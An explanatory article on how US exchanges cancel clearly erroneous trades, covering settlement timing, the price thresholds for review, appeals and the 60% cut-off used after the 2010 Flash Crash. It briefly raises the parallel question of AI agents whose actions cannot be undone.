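# Cancelling erroneous automated trades after the fact, and what this implies for AI actions that cannot be undone

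## What does it mean to cancel a trade that has already happened?

In US stock markets, a clearly erroneous trade is one priced so far from the market that exchange rules allow the exchange to cancel it. A mistyped price or a malfunctioning program can cause such a trade. Cancelling it means declaring the completed trade void, so that neither side owes shares or money. Traders also call this breaking, busting or nullifying the trade. The best-known cancellations followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many US stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes.

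A buyer and seller agree on a price in an instant, but the shares and money normally do not change hands until the next business day, and cancellation depends on that delay.

### From order to settlement

Suppose a fund's trading program has to sell 1,000 shares of a stock that last traded at $20. The program sends an order to a broker, a firm with the right to trade on the exchange. The order is only an offer, which the fund can withdraw until somebody accepts it. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, explained to Congress how limit orders differ from market orders. A limit order sets a price beyond which the sender will not trade, so the sender may not trade at all. A market order takes the best price available, however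 bad it is.

The fund meant to set a limit of $19.90, but its program has a bug and sends a market order. The broker passes it to the exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buy orders with sell orders. Other sellers have just used up the bids near $20, and the next bid in line is for $12. The engine pairs the two orders. (Price bands, which set a moving floor and ceiling for each stock, would now block most trades like this one during regular hours, so the example is a little old-fashioned.)

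That pairing is the trade. The fund owes the buyer 1,000 shares, the buyer owes the fund $12,000, and neither can back out alone.

The exchange then reports the trade to the public through a securities information processor, a service that combines the quotes and trades of every exchange into one feed. The report doesn't change what the two parties owe each other, but it affects everyone else, because screens and trading programs across the country now show the stock at $12.

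The trade also goes to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the clearing house for US shares. Clearing is the stage between the trade and settlement, the final exchange of shares and money. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Concerning NSCC's Ability to Support Industry Efforts* (2026) describes how NSCC checks the trade data and then becomes the buyer to the seller's side and the seller to the buyer's side. NSCC also guarantees settlement, so if the buyer's broker collapses overnight, the fund's broker still gets its money. At the end of the day each market sends NSCC a "Good Night Message" with its trade totals, which NSCC checks against its own. By then the exchange, both brokers and NSCC have recorded the mistaken trade, and it has appeared in the public feed.

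Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, comes last. Since May 2024, the standard has been to settle on the next business day after the trade, or "T+1", according to *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The SEC rule behind this standard allows brokers to contract for later payment or delivery only if the parties expressly agree to it at the time of the trade, and it does not cover some securities, such as government bonds, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New SEC Rules and Amendments Shorten the Standard Securities Transaction Settlement Cycle*.

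The fund's trade, made on a Tuesday morning, therefore settles on Wednesday. A trade made late on Monday night would also settle on Wednesday, because it would belong to Tuesday's session, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other exchanges set the evening of 6 December 2026 for the start of overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time. NSCC has had to extend its hours to match, partly to shorten the time an overnight trade exists without NSCC's guarantee.

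### What a cancellation changes, and what it leaves alone

The fund notices its mistake and complains to the exchange. Under the rules US exchanges adopted in 2009, it generally has 30 minutes from the trade to do so. The exchange generally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest before regular trading opens the next day. These limits appear in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2009), which approved the version filed by NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group.

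If the exchange cancels the trade, the two debts disappear. The fund keeps its shares and the buyer keeps its $12,000, and neither has to return anything because nothing has moved yet. That is a large part of why cancelling is so easy, but faster settlement reduces this advantage. Under T+1, the latest permitted decision falls on the morning of settlement day.

Cancelling a trade also changes the public record. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Amendment Nos. 2, 3, and 4* (1998), on an earlier version of the Nasdaq rule, explains that investors rely on reported trades to understand the market, so "whenever possible" Nasdaq should correct a false report as fast as it can.

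But a correction changes only the record. A few seconds after buying at $12, once bids had returned, the buyer's program sold 1,000 shares on another exchange at $19, for an apparent profit of $7,000. Cancelling the first trade leaves the second in place, so the buyer now owes 1,000 shares that it no longer has coming in. If the stock is back at $20, the buyer must pay $20,000 to replace shares it sold for $19,000, a loss of $1,000 instead of a $7,000 gain.

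A third person, who never dealt with the fund, had left a stop-loss order with a broker, an instruction to sell at the market price if the stock fell to $18. The report of a $12 trade triggered the order, and the shares sold for $18.50. That price is too close to the market price to count as clearly erroneous, so the sale stands even though the $12 trade that triggered it has been cancelled.

Chains of this kind can be long. The SEC (2009) gave the example of a stock that last traded at $20. One firm's faulty computer produces trades above $50 on several exchanges, and other firms' automated systems may follow, spreading the errors. Schapiro told Congress that an order in one stock could set off automated trades in other stocks and in derivatives within milliseconds. An exchange ordinarily takes half an hour to rule, by which time many more trades could have followed.

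Exchanges can cancel the follow-on trades too, but only those whose own prices are far enough out of line. They look at the price of each trade and do not trace which trade caused which, and it is hard to see how they could when thousands of programs react to the same feed. A cancellation removes particular contracts but leaves the reactions to them in place, so the market does not return to where it was before the error.

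### Cancelling, adjusting and halting

Traders also use "cancel" to mean withdrawing an order that nobody has filled. Programs do this constantly, and they don't need permission because there is no counterparty (a party on the other side) to lose a contract. From here on, "cancelling" always means cancelling a trade.

Adjusting a trade means keeping it but changing its terms. An official might rule that the fund did sell 1,000 shares to the buyer, but at $19.90. From 1998 Nasdaq officials could change the price, the number of shares or even the identity of the security, aiming to put both parties as nearly as possible where they would have been without the error. For a buyer who has already resold the shares, this would often be fairer than cancellation, because the buyer still receives them. But an official has to choose the new terms. In 2009 NYSE Arca gave up the power to adjust, leaving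 its officials to break a trade or let it stand, and the SEC found it reasonable to remove a decision that depended so much on the official's judgement. The brokerage Instinet, by contrast, reserves the right in its *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy* both to modify and to cancel trades on its own system.

A halt, unlike a cancellation, stops new trades and leaves existing ones alone. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules, at first for stocks in the S&P 500 index, that paused trading in a stock whose price had moved 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) shows why cancellation is still needed alongside halts. Trades can occur in the moment before a pause reaches every exchange, so the exchanges undertook to review those trades and cancel the ones that were too far from the price that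 had triggered the pause.

### Who decides, and why the parties must accept it

Exchanges are self-regulatory organisations, meaning businesses that US law also makes responsible for writing and enforcing rules for their own members. Each exchange rules on trades made on its own system. FINRA, also a self-regulatory organisation, handles trades that brokers make away from the exchanges.

The SEC oversees the exchanges and FINRA. It approves their rules but leaves decisions on individual trades to them. When an exchange wants to change its rule, it files a proposal, which the SEC publishes for comment and then reviews under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Among other things, the Act requires rules that protect investors and do not discriminate unfairly. NYSE Arca filed its 2009 proposal in April and received approval in September. Coordination between exchanges matters when one stock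 trades in a dozen places at once, and in 2010 twelve exchanges and FINRA filed matching changes on the same day in June and received approval on the same day in September.

In its 2009 order on NYSE Arca, the SEC held that parties should ordinarily honour their trades, so the power to cancel them needs some justification. The SEC allowed an exception where the price indicates an obvious error, reasoning that the two sides are then unlikely to have had "a meeting of the minds" about the terms. This idea from contract law fits a mistyped order better than a trade between two programs, where no person had the terms in mind. Perhaps for that reason, the SEC wanted exchanges to apply specific and objective criteria rather than investigate what anybody intended.

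Members are bound by the exchange's rules because they agreed to them when they joined, before anyone knew who would make the next mistake or who would profit from it. Every trade they make is therefore subject to possible cancellation, and the buyer at $12 never had an unconditional right to shares at that price. Under Instinet's policy, for example, clients accept its right to cancel trades by using the system. Ordinary investors are not members of an exchange, but they trade through brokers who are, usually under account agreements that incorporate the exchange's rules.

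Under FINRA's current rule, an official who declares a trade void must ensure that the parties are notified as soon as practicable, and a party harmed by the decision can generally appeal. Parties cannot appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with other self-regulatory organisations. In 2009, NYSE Arca reserved a similar power to make unappealable rulings in cases involving several markets, because an orderly market might need an immediate and final decision. Members may therefore have the least chance to contest a ruling in the largest episodes, when the most money is at stake.

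### The rules before 2010

Officials on exchange floors could settle disputes over obvious errors long before trading became electronic, but dealers who traded over computer networks had no such official. In *Notice To Members 89-55* (1989), the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then owned Nasdaq and later became FINRA, told members that its rules did not cover such disputes. The firms involved had to sort out even an obvious error themselves, although one of them stood to gain by refusing. The SEC's 1998 order describes a trade on SelectNet, one of Nasdaq's electronic systems, at a price ten dollars a share away from the best quotation. One firm called it an obvious mistake and the other refused to cancel. That complaint helped produce the rule that the SEC approved in April 1990, which let the NASD void a trade with an obvious error in any of its terms, including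 the price, the number of shares or the name of the stock.

The 1998 amendments gave parties about half an hour to complain, instead of until the end of the day. They also let Nasdaq officials act without a complaint when one of Nasdaq's own systems failed, because parties had sometimes not known that anything had gone wrong. Some other exchanges cancelled trades only if the price was off by more than a fixed percentage, while others left the decision to an official, so whether a trade was cancelled could depend on which exchange a computer had sent the order to. The volatile markets of autumn 2008 brought a surge of erroneous trades and made these differences hard to ignore. NYSE Arca led the drafting of common rules, which took effect at ten exchanges on 5 October 2009. According to the SEC, they were the first consistent standard across the US stock exchanges. The SEC approved FINRA's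 corresponding rules that December in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA's Rules* (2009).

The common rules were clearer than the old ones but narrower in one respect. Under the 1990 text, an obvious error in the number of shares was a ground for cancellation, while the 2009 rules were based on price. If a program mistakenly bought a hundred times too much stock at prices close to the market, the trade was still valid.

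The question of what can be undone now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. It arises because these agents, like automated trading systems, can act faster than people can check them. They often do so where there is no settlement delay and no set of rules that everyone affected has accepted in advance.

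## How does an exchange decide that a trade is clearly erroneous?

An exchange decides this mostly by arithmetic. An official finds the stock's last sale price before the disputed trade, calculates how far the disputed price was from it, and checks whether the gap is large enough.

US stock exchanges keep their rules on clearly erroneous trades nearly identical, so NYSE Arca's *Rule 7.10-E. Clearly Erroneous Executions* is a fair guide to all of them. The Texas Stock Exchange's circular *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes that exchange's rule as harmonised with the others. NYSE Arca's definition covers an obvious error "in any term" of a trade, but its officials judge trades by price in all but a few special cases.

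### Which trades qualify for review

Since October 2022, the regular-hours percentages in these rules have applied only to securities outside the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan, the US scheme that sets price bands for most listed stocks. These include rights and warrants, which entitle the holder to buy a company's shares at a set price. A trade in a stock covered by the plan normally stands if it takes place between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. Eastern time at a price inside the band. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) introduced this limit at the exchange Cboe BZX, and NYSE Arca and FINRA were among those that adopted matching rules.

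An exchange can review only a few regular-hours trades in LULD stocks. A trade qualifies if the price bands were unavailable at the time, if a fault in the exchange's own systems let the trade through outside the bands, or if the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had ordered a halt. In a few situations, the exchange can also act when the bands were wrong because they were based on an incorrect price. If the bands were missing, officials judge the trade by the percentages that the LULD plan uses to set its bands. NYSE Arca explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) that under any other standard, an exchange might cancel a trade that working bands would have allowed.

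All trades outside regular hours are still open to review. FINRA explained in the Federal Register (2022) that the price bands operated only during normal market hours, so people who traded in the early morning or evening did not have that protection.

### Who asks for a review, and when officials act unasked

The member firm that sent the mistaken order, for itself or for a customer, makes the request. It must do so in writing within the usual 30 minutes, giving the time, stock symbol, number of shares, price, whether it bought or sold, and why it thinks the trade was clearly erroneous. If another exchange routed the order to NYSE Arca, that exchange has up to 60 minutes after the trade to pass the request on.

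An officer may also accept a late complaint, again for up to 60 minutes, about an "outlier", a trade whose price differs from the reference price by more than three times the normal threshold. The regular-hours threshold for a $20 stock is 10%, so the fund's sale at $12, which was 40% below the reference price, would be an outlier by that measure.

Once a firm has complained, the officer rules on the trade unless both parties agree to withdraw the request. This matters because the market keeps moving while the officer works. Suppose a firm complains that it sold at $37.60, and the stock then drops to $35. The firm would now rather keep the sale. If it could withdraw alone, it could watch the price for the next half hour after any complaint and keep the trade if the price moved in its favor. A firm can still do something similar before it complains, since it can watch the price for most of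 the 30 minutes it has to complain and then decide.

Officers can also act without a complaint. At NYSE Arca, an officer may review any eligible trade, generally within 30 minutes of detecting it. In extraordinary circumstances, the officer has until regular trading starts the next day. If a fault at the exchange let trades through outside the price bands, the officer must cancel them. The officer must also cancel trades that happened during a halt because the halt message wasn't properly sent or received, whatever their price.

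Another special case dates from 2014. A stock may trade at the wrong price for days because everyone has relied on the same badly mistaken information about its issue. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* requires an officer to cancel all the trades in such an episode, again regardless of the percentages, except those that have reached their settlement date and those that were part of an initial public offering. Trades took longer to settle in 2014. They now normally settle one business day after they are made (T+1), so an officer who discovers the mistake on Tuesday can normally no longer cancel Monday's trades. This makes the power to treat several days as one event much less useful.

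In ordinary cases, FINRA differs from the exchanges in that its officers generally review off-exchange trades on their own initiative. A member can request a review if its technical fault caused a trade outside the price bands, but it must certify that the fault was genuine. FINRA generally cancels a trade if an exchange has cancelled others at about the same price and time. But if several exchanges had related trades and any of them let its trades stand, FINRA generally lets the off-exchange trade stand too.

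### Choosing the reference price

The reference price is normally the last sale on any US market before the disputed trade. A single odd trade would distort an average less, and the LULD plan uses a five-minute average. But NYSE Arca told the SEC in 2022 that its officials might not be able to calculate an average quickly enough to rule on time.

The last sale is a poor reference price when a stock falls in small steps. If officials compared each sale only with the one before it, a stock could fall from $40 to below $28 in a dozen steps of 3% without any sale reaching a 5% threshold. In an episode involving 20 or more securities, the exchanges can avoid this problem by agreeing to use prices from one or more earlier moments. They may also agree to review a longer period than the five minutes that defined the episode.

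Sometimes the last sale price is itself wrong. NYSE Arca gave the example of a company that replaces every ten of its shares with one new share. The old shares closed at $5, so the new ones should be worth about $50, but the stock opens at $5 because traders have missed the change. The price bands then form around that price, from $4.50 to $5.50, and every sale inside them looks normal even though sellers are receiving about a tenth of what their shares are worth. An officer can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel trades on that basis.

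Another of NYSE Arca's examples starts with a stock at $20. A large buy order pushes it to the top of its band, $22, and triggers a pause. The buyer then cancels the order. When trading resumes, the only quotations left are an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90, and the LULD plan takes the midpoint, $50, as the new reference price. The new bands run from $45 to $55, so a trade at more than double the stock's recent price would be inside them. The rule gives the officer less discretion in this case. The officer must use $22, the limit the stock reached before the pause, as the reference price when reviewing the trade.

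Outside regular hours, and for securities outside the LULD plan, officials have more freedom to choose the reference price. They may use a different one after important news, in extreme volatility, when a stock has barely traded for some time, or during widespread system failures, if a fair and orderly market requires it. When the exchanges revised their rules in 2010, the asset manager BlackRock and another firm, CSS, objected that similar freedom could defeat the aim of making cancellations less arbitrary, according to the SEC's order of that September. CSS also warned of mass confusion. The exchange BATS replied that it was "critical" to keep some discretion, because the last sale would sometimes be the wrong measure.

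The example of the exchanged shares shows that BATS was right about the need. But the objectors were also right that a fixed percentage does little to constrain the decision if an official can choose the price it applies to.

### Applying the threshold

With the reference price fixed, the officer looks up the numerical guideline, the percentage distance at which a trade becomes clearly erroneous.

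| Reference price or situation | Regular hours (only securities outside the LULD plan) | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |
| Leveraged funds | No separate guideline, because the LULD plan covers them | Regular-hours percentage multiplied by the fund's leverage |

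The firm that complains must have sold too low or bought too high. A gap exactly equal to the guideline is enough. The steps in the table produce some odd jumps. If the last sale was at $25.00, a sale must be at $22.50 or below to qualify, but if the last sale was at $25.01, a sale at $23.75 qualifies.

Leveraged funds aim to move by a multiple of an index's change, often two or three times as much, so a large swing in their price is weaker evidence of a mistake. Exchanges therefore multiply the regular-hours percentage by the fund's leverage, even for evening trades. At a price of $40, the evening threshold is 10% for a fund with double leverage, the same as for an ordinary stock, and 15% for a fund with triple leverage.

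### A sale at $37.60

Suppose a security last sold at $40.00, and a firm's program then sells 1,000 units at $37.60. That is $2.40, or 6%, below the reference price of $40.00, so the firm has received $2,400 less than it would have at that price. Whether the firm can get the sale cancelled depends on when it took place and what else was happening in the market.

If the sale was an isolated case in regular hours, and the security was outside the LULD plan, the threshold is 5% and the cut-off is $38.00. The sale was below that, so the exchange can cancel it. At 5 p.m. the threshold is 10% and the cut-off is $36.00, so the same sale stands. The same cut-off applies, and the sale stands, if it was one of a group of possibly erroneous trades in 5 to 19 securities within five minutes. In an episode involving 20 or more securities, the threshold is 30%, so the exchange could cancel the sale only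 if the price had been $28.00 or less.

A small change in the reference price can reverse the result. If someone else had sold at $39.50 just before the firm's order arrived, the gap would be only 4.8%, and even the isolated regular-hours sale would stand.

The 5% guideline no longer applies during regular trading hours to an ordinary stock in the LULD plan. The guidelines still apply outside regular hours, and the hours they cover are growing. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of the exchanges and FINRA, set out price bands for the new overnight session, which are expected to start on the same date as the session. The SEC approved the amendment in August in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The early-morning and evening sessions still have no price bands.

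These overnight bands are wide enough that a trader could still request cancellation of some trades within them under the older rules. For most stocks, the floor is 20% below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. If both were $40, the floor would be $32, and a sale at $35 could go through. That sale would be 12.5% below the last price, past the 10% guideline for trading outside regular hours, so the seller could ask for cancellation. Nasdaq proposed to rely on its clearly erroneous rules at night as well, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026).

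### Why a wider incident gives each trader less protection

It may seem harsh that the firm loses its remedy because other people's trades went wrong in the same five minutes. Its own mistake and loss are the same either way, and when the program sent the order, the firm could not have known how many other securities would be involved.

The text of NYSE Arca's rule only partly explains the high threshold for large episodes. So many trades may be affected that the market needs "immediate finality", meaning that people must know at once which of their trades will stand. A high threshold helps because it leaves most trades alone, so someone who bought at 6% below the earlier price can go on trading without waiting for a ruling.

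Another reason, which the rule doesn't mention, is that a price gap is weaker evidence of error when many prices move together. If one stock suddenly drops 6% and nothing else moves, somebody has probably made a mistake, but if 30 stocks drop 6%, investors more likely meant to sell, and a buyer at the lower price has done nothing unusual. Cancelling many trades also does more harm, because it affects more buyers who have already resold their shares, like the buyer at $12.

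None of this explains why the threshold should be 30% rather than 20% or 40%. Before September 2010, the guideline was 10% for any event involving five or more securities, but the exchanges could choose a higher figure on the day. They gave up that discretion after the Flash Crash. With a fixed 30%, traders at least know in advance which trades could be cancelled.

Protection sometimes increases as an incident grows. In an event with 5 to 19 securities, the guideline is 10% regardless of the stock's price or the time of day. That is a much higher threshold than the usual 3% or 6% for a stock above $50. But for a $20 stock in the evening, it is lower than the isolated-case guideline of 20%, so the stock's owner is better protected if a few other stocks also trade at erroneous prices at the same time. Once 20 securities are involved, almost everyone has less protection than in an isolated case.

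### What else an officer may take into account

For isolated cases the rules also list "additional factors". An officer may consider, among other things:

- system malfunctions, and doubts about whether the reported trades and quotations were valid
- news about the company, a stock split, a reorganisation or a recent initial public offering
- a recent halt or resumption of trading
- the stock's volume and volatility, its usual trading pattern and overall market conditions

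These factors count only for trades outside regular hours or in securities outside the LULD plan, and never in an event that involves five or more securities. They can't be used to cancel a trade whose price is too close to the reference price to meet the guidelines. The SEC explained in 2010 that exchanges had discretion only to let some trades beyond the guidelines stand. Suppose a company announces a takeover bid for it at 6 p.m., and its stock jumps from $40 to $46. Someone who bought at $46 paid 15% above the last sale, well past the 10% guideline, but the news explains the price, so the officer can let the trade stand.

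Firms disagreed in 2010 about whether officers should have this latitude. The brokerage Newedge complained that exchanges seemed able to cancel trades for many reasons besides price, and it wanted "no-bust" zones, price ranges within which a trade could never be cancelled. Knight Capital, a trading firm whose runaway orders would test the rules two years later, asked for a "principles-based approach" instead of numerical thresholds, especially for thinly traded stocks and after major news.

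Knight's approach would probably have produced fairer rulings in unusual cases. But the other side of the trade couldn't predict the ruling, so it couldn't safely resell the shares or hedge against a fall in their price until the ruling arrived. With a fixed number, a buyer can check within seconds whether a purchase might be cancelled. The exchanges have since moved most of the way towards Newedge's position, and a daytime trade inside its price band is now nearly always final.

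### The decision, the notice and the appeal

If a complaint arrives in time and meets the guidelines, NYSE Arca notifies the counterparty as soon as practicable, generally within 30 minutes. The officer may ask both sides for written information, which they have 30 minutes to supply. Each side may ask to see what the other sent. The decision is normally due within 30 minutes of the complaint.

These deadlines overlap, which is hard on the counterparty. If a trade takes place at 10:00, the complaint may arrive at 10:30, and both the notice and the decision may come at 11:00. The buyer could treat the shares as its own for an hour before learning of the dispute and the outcome almost together.

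The exchange promptly tells both parties the result, and a member that disagrees can appeal by email within 30 minutes of hearing it. The appeal goes to a panel of three: the exchange's chief regulatory officer or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms. The exchange keeps a pool of at least ten such representatives, calls on them about equally often, and excludes anyone connected with a party to the trade. The representatives probably know how trading works, though their own firms may one day want the same kind of ruling. The panel generally decides on the day of the trade, but has until the next trading day if the appeal arrives after 3 p.m.

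The panel can overturn or modify the officer's decision. Its ruling is final within the exchange, but either party can still take the dispute to arbitration. If the panel upholds the officer, the member that appealed pays $500. That fee might make a firm hesitate to appeal over the $2,400 at stake in the sale at $37.60, but it would hardly matter on a sale of a million shares.

The panel cannot review some rulings, including the joint rulings by several markets mentioned earlier. One paragraph of NYSE Arca's rule lets a member appeal when an officer cancels a trade outside the price bands, but the appeals paragraph it refers to bars the panel from reviewing those decisions.

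## Which trades were cancelled after the Flash Crash of 2010, and why?

In May 2010 the exchanges' common rules still let them choose a percentage above the 10% guideline when an incident involved five or more securities. On 6 May they chose 60%, and cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least that far above or below the security's last sale at or before 2:40. They let almost all other trades stand.

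The day had begun with worries about Greek government debt, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 3.9%. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, Schapiro told Congress the following week, leaving it more than 9% below the previous day's close. It regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2%. Share prices closely followed the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value tracks that index. The regulators' final report of 30 September 2010 attributed the crash to one large sale of these futures during an already bad day, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Most shares fell roughly in line with the market. About 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of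 May 6, 2010* (2010), published on 18 May by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The other 14% fell further, some of them to a cent.

### What the exchanges cancelled

The CFTC and SEC staffs counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. These covered about 5.6 million shares, worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 p.m. prices. Over the previous five weeks, the exchanges had cancelled an average of about 118 trades, apparently per day. They still cancelled only about one in 400 of the trades made in the 20 minutes after 2:40.

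Early counts were lower. Schapiro told Congress on 11 May that "we understand" the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *NASDAQ Cancels Trades On 296 Companies* (2010) had already given a different number. Each exchange was then publishing its own list. The staffs' later figure covered every trade that any exchange or FINRA had identified as broken that day, including about 2,500 made before 2:40 or after 3:00. The gap is probably at least partly because Schapiro was describing only the trades that fell under the 60% rule. About half of the trades cancelled after 3:00 were less than 60% from the 2:40 price, so officials must have used another standard for them, presumably the ordinary one for isolated errors.

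Of the 326 securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a stock. The list included no company in the Dow and only 12 in the S&P 500, though Apple and Amazon were among the stocks affected. One of the funds, Vanguard Total Stock Market, owns shares in nearly every US public company. At 2:55:32 p.m., several minutes into the market's recovery, it traded at 15 cents a share. Nobody could have believed the fund was nearly worthless, because its holdings were trading close to their usual prices at that moment.

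Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 trades, 59% of the total, and NYSE Arca cancelled 4,903. The New York Stock Exchange itself cancelled none. The SEC and CFTC staffs thought this was probably because it slowed trading in any stock whose price had moved too far, which gave people on its floor time to find buyers. Critics replied that the slowdown had made things worse elsewhere by sending sell orders to exchanges that had run out of buyers. The staffs had not settled that dispute in May, but they noted that nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade on the New York exchange at all, so its slowdown could not have affected them directly.

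Options and futures exchanges decided separately whether to cancel trades. Schapiro said that several options exchanges cancelled some of the afternoon's trades the next day. CME Group (2010), which runs the market for S&P 500 futures, cancelled no trades and changed no prices, because it had found no trades that appeared erroneous and no participant had reported any. A trader who had bought an ETF at a collapsed price and sold futures to offset the risk could therefore have the ETF purchase cancelled and still be bound by the futures sale.

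### Prices of a cent and of $100,000

The most extreme prices came from stub quotes. A market maker is a firm that commits to always quoting prices at which it will buy and sell a stock. A firm that didn't want to trade could technically meet this duty by offering to buy at a cent and sell at $100,000. Schapiro described these stub quotes as placeholders that nobody expected the market to reach.

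On 6 May prices fell to the stub quotes. At 2:47:47 p.m. the best bid for the consulting company Accenture was about $30, and seven seconds later it was one cent. Market orders to sell used up one bid after another, and the falling prices triggered stop-loss orders that used up more. Once the real bids were gone, the next sell order was filled at the stub quote. In the same second, other people were buying Accenture for more than $30. Petruno reported in *'Clearly erroneous' trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* that the electricity company Exelon fell from about $40 to 41 cents, and Boston Beer from $56 to one cent.

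Some market orders to buy also executed at extremely high prices. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's traded at $99,999.9999 at 2:57:08 p.m. At that price, a buyer of 100 shares would owe nearly $10 million. Across all securities, 1,205 trades were priced more than 90% above the 2:40 p.m. price, and their buyers had agreed to pay about $457 million for some 268,000 shares. If the exchanges had not cancelled these trades, a few careless orders could have ruined the people or firms that sent them.

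More than a third of the cancelled trades, 7,416, were at five cents or less. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, made about three-quarters of these sales. A short seller who receives one cent for a share can gain at most that cent, but loses almost $40 if the stock returns to $40. Nobody would choose such a trade, so the price alone is good evidence that the seller did not intend it.

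The exchange BATS handled 16.5% of the trades in those 20 minutes but only 5.3% of the cancelled ones. The staffs suggested this might be because BATS did not renew stub quotes once an order had used them up. Later in 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*, market makers in securities without a trading pause now had to quote within 30% of the best available price.

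The case for calling these trades erroneous and cancelling them rested on price alone, because it is hard to find an error behind them. The staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order. Nasdaq (2010) announced that its own systems had worked properly and that it had no sign of a technical failure at any of its members. The programs had sent market orders, which were executed at the best prices available. Schapiro observed that automated systems will follow their coded logic whatever the outcome, while a person would probably have stopped.

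### What the line at 60% did

The staffs sorted the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 by how far each trade's price was from the security's 2:40 price. Their figures leave out trades with unreliable time stamps, so the bottom row is lower than the total number of cancellations.

| Distance from the 2:40 price | Trades below it | Trades above it | Result in May 2010 | Result with a 30% threshold |
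|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 4,912,125 | 2,108,076 | Stood | Would stand |
| 10% to 30% | 76,813 | 11,002 | Stood | Would stand |
| 30% to 60% | 10,313 | 668 | Stood | Would be cancelled |
| 60% or more | 14,473 | 1,634 | Cancelled | Would be cancelled |

Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, belongs in the third row. Its last price at 2:40 was about $61.65. At 2:47:15 it reached $39.37, a fall of 36%, and stayed there for about four seconds. About a minute later it was back above $60, and it closed at $60.95, according to The Trade. Someone who sold 100 shares at the low received $3,937 for stock worth $6,095 at the close. The sale stood because its price was above the 60% cut-off of about $24.66. Under the 30% threshold that the exchanges adopted in September, the cut-off would have been about $43.15, and they would have cancelled the sale.

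Near the cut-off, a one-cent difference in price could determine whether a trade was cancelled. Suppose a stock traded at $50 at 2:40, so that the cut-off was $20. A person who sold 1,000 shares at $20.01 received $29,990 less than the shares had been worth at 2:40, while a person who sold the same number at $20.00 got them back and lost nothing, provided the stock recovered. It is hard to say that either seller had been more careless, or that either buyer had more reason to suspect a mistake.

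Sellers in the 30% to 60% range received about $48 million. The percentages imply that their shares had been worth between $76 million and $91 million at 2:40, so they lost between $28 million and $42 million. Sellers in the 10% to 30% range lost more in total, between $79 million and $167 million by the same method, because there were many more of them, though some of that loss reflects the fall in the whole market. Lowering the threshold to 30% would not have helped anyone in this larger group.

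Rochelle Rittmaster, a scientist, lost thousands of dollars when a stop-loss order sold her stock during the plunge, and the exchanges did not cancel the sale. She was at work at the time and learned of it afterwards. She told Moon (2010), in *Wall Street's new gamble*, that it was unfair for the exchanges to blame a glitch but cancel only the trades that were 60% out of line. She wanted them to cancel every trade made in that period. Smith, in *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?*, found that sellers whose trades fell just short of the cutoff were frustrated, and that bargain hunters whose purchases were cancelled were "seething". The staffs' May figures count trades rather than people, so they don't show how much of the loss fell on small investors.

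Rittmaster had a point, since sellers at 55% and 65% below the 2:40 price had suffered from the same collapse. But her remedy would have been much worse, because it would have undone millions of trades that nobody had complained about. More than seven million trades took place in those 20 minutes, nearly all at prices close to normal.

### Who chose 60%, and why it took so long

Officials from the stock exchanges agreed on the standard among themselves as the market closed, and Nasdaq said it had coordinated the process. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, Nasdaq then cancelled the trades on its own initiative, under a rule that allowed no appeal, although many firms had also filed requests. Eric Noll, an executive vice president at Nasdaq, told a House committee that the executives had compromised on 60%, according to the blogger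 Jer's (2010) account of the hearing in *Investors Riled Over 60% Rule From Stock Markets Bizzare 20-Minute Crash*. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the number, which is consistent with a compromise.

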